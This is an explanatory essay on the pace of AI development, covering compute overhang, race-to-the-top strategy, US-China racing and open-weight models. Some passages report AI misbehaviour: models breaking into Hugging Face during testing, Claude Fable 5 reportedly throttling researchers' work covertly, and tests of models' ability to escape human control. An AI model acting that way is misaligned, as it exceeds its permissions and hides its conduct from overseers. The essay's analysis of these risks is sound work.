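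OpenAI was more cautious in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. It now describes that caution as suited to a world in which AI advances in sudden jumps. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and one of Askell's co-authors, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can release a model slowly and still learn from its use.

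Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits, and he listed speeding up an unsafe race among those harms. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* thought ChatGPT had already sped up the race massively and made coordination harder. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* that by June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were calling for an international body able to slow frontier development.

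### Would a pause end in a jump?

Another argument against stopping concerns *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI models. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the argument with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, developers could train models with far more compute, and capabilities might jump in a short time. This stored potential is called *compute overhang* or *hardware overhang*.

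Altman used the same idea in 2023 as a reason to build AI early. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be less unused compute (a smaller "overhang"). *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang.

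How big would the jump be? *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. A developer that pauses might quickly catch up to where it would have been, or it might resume at its old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Let *g* be normal progress per year, *p* the length of the pause in years, and *k* the share of the lost ground that the developer quickly recovers. The jump is then *kgp*, and the lasting delay is (1 − *k*)*p*. For a one-year pause, with Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, this gives:

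| Share recovered, *k* | Jump after the pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 1 | 14 points | none |

*Cruxes for overhang* puts the truth somewhere in the middle. The table also shows that two common objections to a pause, that it ends in a large jump and that the developer permanently loses its lead, can't both apply in full. If there is a large jump, the developer soon regains most of its position, though rivals may have taken customers in the meantime. If the developer never regains its lead, the jump is small.

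Even if capability catches up fully after the pause, it is never higher on any date than it would have been without the pause. But people lose the chance to study the intermediate models that would have come along the way. The stored-compute argument is therefore strongest if people would have learned a great deal from those models, and weaker if researchers can use the pause to understand the models they already have.

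The amount of compute at stake could be large. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since early 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. But that growth drew on a large existing chip industry, and by spring 2026 chips were scarce. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen about 30 per cent since November. In a short pause, customers would probably use most of the chips no longer needed for training, and developers could switch them back to training afterwards. A long pause would probably also reduce orders for new chips, since companies buy them partly because they expect better models.

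Little historical evidence supports a large jump. AI Impacts looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found no clear one. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, which discusses that work, gives land speed records as a partial case, but the effect didn't last. Still, people rarely stop developing a technology while its main input keeps getting cheaper, so there may be few cases to find. The overhang argument also applies mainly to a pause that ends all at once. If governments raised a limit on training runs in steps, developers would use the accumulated compute gradually.

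### Who decides where the top is?

On 2 December 2026 Mowshowitz published a critique of Amodei's November essay. In his view, Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on standards, and this leads others to join both races. That could be worthwhile if the resulting standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". If so, its rivals copy an inadequate standard and reach the danger sooner. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could pursue the race to the top from second place.

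Amodei answered part of this critique in an essay published before it. He writes that a race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He concedes mistakes but thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy. The record can't show whether he is right, because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

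Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree most about whether careful engineering is enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to succeed or how he would recognise failure in time. A promise to stop is hard to rely on unless the company says in advance what evidence would make it stop.

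Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic setting the rules at all. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may prefer rules that suit its own position, even if it is sincere.

Amodei now accepts that setting an example and making voluntary promises are not enough. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and for governments to have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. In November, he also called for limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Governments would then decide what counts as careful enough, but Anthropic would still influence that decision, since it wrote its own legislative proposal and intends to back it with substantial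 funding. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

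## The view that a country which slows down will lose

Many people share Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state could build powerful AI first, and some of them conclude that the United States shouldn't slow down at all. A company that loses customers to a competitor can win them back with a better product, but these people think a country that falls behind in AI may never get a chance to recover.

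### The case for national speed

People who hold this view argue that if AI systems could do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could enlarge its skilled workforce by running more chips. Its economy would grow faster and it would develop new weapons sooner. It would also improve its AI faster, so a small lead could become a large one. At the extreme, it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to dominate the world.

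It would then matter a great deal which country led. An authoritarian government with that much power could end free elections at home and abroad, and watch and control people so closely that nobody could remove it. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have to lead so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

A rival's systems may also be less safe, and if a catastrophe can start in any country, slowing down the more careful one won't prevent it. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei said in early 2025 that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was the worst his company had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), an article on safety in China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published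 a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of them.

Some supporters go further and argue that speed makes caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts. In early 2025, Amodei similarly wanted to hold a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of it to work on safeguards. He thought that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either of them from pushing ahead.

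President Trump put the case more bluntly in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. Later that month, however, he signed a voluntary safety accord with American AI companies. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the president's instinct was right.

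Amodei's version is narrower. He wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as wanting to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies breathing room. His main tool for preserving the lead is export controls on chips. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Trump and Amodei both value the lead, but Amodei would give up some of it to slow down, while Trump wants to keep it.

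### How large is the lead?

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Test scores show a similar gap. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's seven-month average comes from the same kind of comparison. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has said the gap is six to nine months.

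The gap seems to have changed little since early 2025. Amodei estimated then that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to 10 months older, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. But because progress is faster, a lead of the same length is now a larger difference in capability. On Epoch AI's capability index, a seven-month lead is less than 5 points at the rate before April 2024, which was 8 points a year, and about 8 points at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

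These comparisons leave out private models. They also partly measure the gap between open and closed models, because most Chinese developers release the weights of their best models and the leading American developers don't. That may be changing, as Thorbecke reports that Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. If other Chinese developers do the same, China will be closer to the frontier than its open-weight models suggest.

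An average over many tests can also hide how far behind a country is in the ability that worries a government most. A country could trail by seven months overall but be level, or a year behind, in cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have one just as good within months. For a government deciding how long it has to repair vulnerable software, the time until a Chinese developer matches Mythos in cyberattacks matters more than the average gap.

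The gap between American and Chinese AI is surprisingly small given that, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Copying explains part of this. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would roughly double without it, so copying removes about half of the lead the United States would otherwise have. American companies therefore can't widen the lead much just by moving faster. The estimate also implies that Chinese progress would slow somewhat if American progress did.

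### How much time could a lead buy?

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American developers cut their pace in half while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 14 months. Americans would have 14 months to study advances that would normally arrive in seven.

More generally, let *L* be the lead in months, *f* the share of normal speed that the leader keeps up, and *r* the share that the follower keeps up. If the follower is faster, the lead lasts

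*L*/(*r* − *f*) months.

If Chinese developers depended on American advances so much that they slowed to three-quarters of their normal speed, the same lead would last 28 months. The follower's response therefore matters as much as the size of the lead, and nobody has measured that response. These figures assume that American developers would slow down together. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November 2026, the United States lost little of its lead because Google and others kept releasing models.

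How large a lead would be large enough? Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks they keep asking for more because they overestimate China's other advantages:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much.
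- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power can't replace the advanced chips that it lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese and American developers train on much the same internet text, and the specialised training data that increasingly matters is at an earlier stage in China.

This is good evidence that an American slowdown wouldn't suddenly make China faster. It doesn't show that a long slowdown would be safe, because if the United States slowed down enough, Chinese developers could overtake it just by continuing at their usual speed.

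### Is China racing for the same goal?

The case for speed is stronger if China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it is, at least in public. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government sees their work as vital to national security.

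Chinese policy also gives safety some weight. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said no company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone.

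Chinese developers have started to publish more about safety. Thorbecke reports that Tencent released an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of one of its models. A safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of the ability to escape control in them. These examples are very recent, but they make it harder to argue that Chinese developers will ignore safety whatever Americans do.

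Other evidence is less reassuring. Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering, according to Thorbecke. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has called for international cooperation on AI that improves itself, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes that prospect seriously. A secret state programme would leave few public traces. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that China is certain to race, but not to establish that China isn't racing or won't start.

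### The argument against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. They accept most of the premises of the case for racing: AGI may be feasible soon, the first country to control it may gain a decisive advantage, its rivals' security may depend on which country that is, and other countries may race. They judge racing only by national self-interest, so a reader can accept their conclusion without caring equally about people in every country.

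They first list the dangers a race would pose to its winner. An AI system might escape human control. The people who control AGI might misuse it, or a rival might start a war to stop a country from getting it. Societies might break down under a series of rapid disruptions, or gradually hand so much power to AI systems that they couldn't take it back. Building an AI that does what its owner wants solves only the first of these problems. The others also require treaties, laws and institutions, and faster AI research does little to speed those up.

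A nuclear power is reluctant to attack another because the enemy would strike back with the missiles that survived. If AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or if a government merely believed it could, both sides would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. A race to develop AI would leave less time to negotiate ways of preventing this.

Their most original argument is that safety research itself depends on being able to hold AI back. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of AI capability that a developer can handle safely, and capability research raises the level it has built. Development is safe as long as the AI stays below the level the developer can handle, and testing shows how close it is.

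Suppose tests show that the next model would exceed that level. The warning prevents harm only if the developer can delay or withhold the model, which Carlsmith calls *capability restraint*. A company or country that believes it must win at all costs can't do this. Tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of progress and audits for hidden goals then lose much of their value, because nobody can act on the results. Restraint also matters for methods of using a model safely even if it might work against its developers. Most researchers accept that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so developers who rely on them will eventually need restraint.

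If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. Competition also tempts developers to assign more of their staff and AI systems to building the next model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would bring dominance. A country with AI 15 generations ahead of its rival's might dominate that rival, but a country one generation ahead might not. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance, partly because military strength depends on having large numbers of important weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, similarly objects that people who treat a lead in models as decisive neglect manufacturing, energy and alliances. Rivals can also steal a model or sabotage a data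 centre. If AI improved itself so quickly that the leader pulled far ahead, the leader would be more likely to lose control of the AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in payoff tables. The version below shows one country's payoffs, and they warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
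|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this stops being true in the third row, where racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But racing there is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race.

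The gains from cooperation turn this into an assurance game. In the last row, if the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 5*p* from holding back and 1 + 2*p* from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above one-third.

A country can also influence *p*, which matters even in the third row. Suppose the rival would be 60 per cent likely to hold back if it saw the country hold back, but only 20 per cent likely if it saw the country race. The expected payoff would then be 1.8 for holding back and 1.4 for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think countries do have this influence, because a country that races persuades its rival that it must race too. They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because a disaster such as human extinction may be much worse than losing. If it is, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and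 a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

### Does restraint need a lead?

A supporter of national speed can accept Carlsmith's model and draw the opposite conclusion. Restraint is useful only if a country can slow down without falling behind a hostile rival, and a country that is level with its rival can't. The need for restraint is then a reason to build a lead. An agreement could also let both countries slow down safely, but only if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

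This is a good reply, but it supports some ways of building a lead much better than others. Export controls and better protection against theft can widen the gap without making American AI arrive sooner, whereas racing uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide.

Suppose that two countries are equally advanced and that both would normally reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months. One doubles its speed, gets almost to that level in 12 months and then stops. If its rival has learned nothing from it, the leader can wait another 12 months before the rival catches up. The world still has 24 months before anyone reaches the dangerous level, the same as without the race. If the rival has copied some of the leader's advances, the world has less time.

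Racing can still make the time for safety research more useful, since researchers would spend the last 12 months with models close to the dangerous ones, and those models might do some of the research. But Alexander's conditions for careful companies then apply to countries too: the later months must be worth much more than the earlier ones, and the leader must actually stop.

Export controls protect the American lead, but they may also make it harder to reach an agreement that would reduce the need for that lead. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. But a rival that can't buy chips may see a proposal for joint pacing as another attempt to hold it back. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance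 system", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have at least started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These arrangements let the countries exchange information but don't limit what either may build. They could still help in a crisis, for example if one country needed to explain that an AI system acting without orders had attacked the other's computers.

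Trump and Xi met again in November at the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Shenzhen. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese account of their discussion of AI was a single line, calling for the countries to communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders didn't want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, called that the lowest imaginable bar.

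Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that for an agreement to replace a lead in AI, countries would have to be able to verify one another's compliance and punish violations severely, perhaps through economic sanctions. Large data centres are relatively easy to monitor, but monitoring will become harder as developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this might provide more time but can't tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

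Sharing safety methods is easier, because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That exchange made both countries safer without requiring them to trust each other.

### What would show that a lead buys caution?

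The clearest evidence that a lead would be used to slow down would be a country or company that said in advance how large a lead it needed, reached it and then slowed down. Amodei came closest in 2025, when he set a target of a two-year lead. The United States never reached it, yet he is asking for a slowdown with a lead of a year or less. This suggests that he is sincere about using a lead to slow down, but he doesn't control US policy.

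The government's behaviour suggests otherwise. Sacks said of a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts", and if that is always true, no lead is ever large enough to allow a slowdown. The administration has also at times treated the lead as something it could trade. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. Companies have also used the race to argue against rules that have little to do with safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's claim that restrictions on copyrighted material would damage American prospects against China.

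A change in the gap between American and Chinese models would provide a better test. If tighter export controls gave the United States a lead of 18 months, researchers could check whether American developers then tested their models for longer and left more time between releases. If they did neither, they would be using the larger lead to go faster or to earn more. Researchers could also watch whether Chinese models caught up during an American slowdown. If the gap stayed about the same, that would mean Chinese developers had been relying on American advances, and the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than Amodei fears. Neither test has been possible, because the gap has barely moved since early 2025.

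Even a large national lead might not make any one company more careful. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that spent six months of the country's lead on extra testing could fall behind another American company before a Chinese one caught up.

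## The view that openness and many rivals give more scrutiny

Advocates of open-weight models think the greater danger is having too few competitors. If a handful of companies keep the best models closed, those companies choose which tests to run, which results to publish and which outsiders get access. Open models would let thousands of other people look for faults that a developer missed or chose not to disclose.

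A group of technology companies put this case to the US government on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

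The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also want defenders of computer systems to have models as capable as the attackers'.

### What extra testers can find

Suppose a model has a hidden fault, and each outside team that studies it has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If *n* teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for five teams and 87 per cent for 100. Five teams inside the developer might each have a 20 per cent chance because they know the model better, but their combined chance would be only 67 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a large number of outsiders could be more likely than a few experts to find a fault.

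The calculation depends on the teams working in different ways. If all 100 run the same public benchmark, they will mostly miss the same faults. Outsiders are also useful because an insider may find a fault and keep quiet about it.

The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which runs most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect. A programmer can find and correct the faulty lines in open-source software, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Weights released without the training data are also more like a finished program than its source code.

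### An experiment that needed open weights

Even so, researchers can do things with a model's weights that they can't do through a paid interface. One example is PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems can improve other AI models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes its results in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026).

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent must do this further training itself on an open-weight model, and its score reflects how well the retrained model performs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best system in March 2026 with 23.2 per cent. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 34.1 per cent. Locus, an agent that runs Opus 5 inside software that organises its work, scored 44.7 per cent.

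Someone who pays for a closed model usually sends it text and gets text back. Even if the developer offers some retraining, the developer keeps the parameters private and limits the retraining methods. In this experiment, the agent has to change the parameters, using whatever method it chooses. The benchmark team also checked Locus's results for cheating and for contamination, the leaking of test material into training.

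The experiment gives outsiders a public measure of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to build better AI. Without one, they depend largely on what developers report about themselves. The agents with the best scores ran on closed models, which shows the limits of open ones. One of the models the agents retrained, Qwen3-1.7B, has only 1.7 billion parameters, so success on it may not carry over to frontier models.

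Researchers who download weights can also repeat an experiment on the same model, but a company can change a paid model without telling them. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion article, claims that AI researchers found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 covertly throttling their work. According to the article, Anthropic responded by making the throttling visible, and security researchers had to turn to open models.

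### The charge of regulatory capture

Some supporters of openness also think leading companies want safety rules in order to shut out rivals. This would be a form of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

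In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI czar, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could simply slow down. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

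Some people who don't oppose regulation share this worry. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, believes many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine. But he told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that they shouldn't be allowed to form a "safety cartel". In the same article, Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies asked for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them.

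Rules that require audits can favour large companies because an audit costs much the same whatever the company's size. If an audit cost $20 million, it would take 0.03 per cent of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was reportedly heading for in August 2026, but 40 per cent of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million.

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions largely answer the point about startups, as long as lawmakers keep them.

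They don't help a large challenger such as Meta, which Townhall considers the most exposed competitor. But Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. A test that blocked or delayed an open release would hurt it more than the expense of an audit. Whether that would be capture depends on whether the model was dangerous.

Critics also question the independence of the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. They don't prove METR's work is biased, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is evidence that it can be independent.

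In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which is also hard to reconcile with the capture theory. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of helping to cause the ban with its own warnings. Anthropic's public statements in 2026 used words about risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI's. Such warnings were a risky way to win business, though Anthropic may have miscalculated.

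The companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many other signatories build products on those models. OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, but signing a letter required little of them.

A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine it closely, but doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains can probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants, yet the public is better off with those rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. A better test is whether the rule would reduce harm, whoever proposed it, and whether a cheaper rule would work as well.

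### Slow adoption and time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society has as little time as Amodei believes. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. Each happens at its own speed. A new language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. The editor spreads only as programmers learn to use it and companies reorganise their work. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, adoption lags decades behind capability because institutions and regulators slow it down.

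If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Epoch AI's capability index measures the wrong kind of pace, because a model could improve quickly while hospitals and power companies took years to rely on it. Outsiders would have those years to find its faults. They therefore want policymakers to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Jotwell, a website of legal reviews, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms AI already causes.

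This argument works well for harms that depend on widespread use, such as harm from an unreliable medical system. It works less well for harms that need only one user, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so slow adoption gave Hugging Face no protection. Its own defences protected it, which supports the case for resilience.

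Developers also adopt AI much faster than hospitals do. Willison writes that Anthropic produces 80 per cent of its code with its own coding tool. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, slow adoption elsewhere won't hold that development back. Stephens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, don't expect this to end in superintelligence, an idea they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible has much less reason to count on decades of adaptation.

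### What developers disclose

If rivalry encouraged openness by itself, developers should have become more transparent as the field grew more crowded. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough test. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with 34 on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects.

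Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part.

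The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects on the economy. Most published the results of safety and capability tests but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much a high test result depends on memorized answers.

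The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024, introduced 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Still, some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

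A developer can release a model's weights for anyone to examine and still say little about how the model was made. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. The published group averages imply about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which did not release the weights of their flagship models.

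Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score depends more on the priority it gives to transparency than on pressures across the industry. This is evidence against both blaming competition for all the secrecy and expecting competition to end it. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. The kind of customer that companies compete for may therefore matter more than the number of competitors.

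### The papers DeepMind held back

Competition can also make companies publish less research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini model look bad, according to *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), Ars Technica's republication of the story. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

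The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. That delay would hardly matter in many sciences, but in 2025 and 2026 OpenAI released about three new versions of its models every six months. By the time a paper appeared, the model it described might be out of use.

*DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes a researcher who told a newspaper that they couldn't imagine DeepMind publishing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Publication let scientists everywhere study and improve it. It also gave OpenAI the basis for its GPT models, according to Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

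All these articles rely on one newspaper's anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another. But the sources were in a position to know, and what they describe fits Google's commercial interest. Their account is direct evidence that rivalry can reduce scrutiny, because outsiders can't check findings they never see.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Developers keep information from the public because rivals could use it, criminals could misuse it, or it could help someone sue them. The ways outsiders can still check a developer's work depend on which reason applies.

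| Reason | What a developer might withhold | Who could still check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | A new training method | Evaluators bound to secrecy, and everyone once an embargo ends |
| Misuse | Instructions that make a model help with a weapon | Government testers and vetted specialists |
| Legal exposure | The sources of its training data | Courts and regulators, or auditors with legal protection |

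A company that lists its data sources takes a large legal risk, because it may give evidence to the next person who sues. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Townhall calls for developers to be liable for harm, partly because the cost of liability grows with what a product does. But liability could discourage a company from recording the faults it finds, unless courts punish it more severely for failing to look for them.

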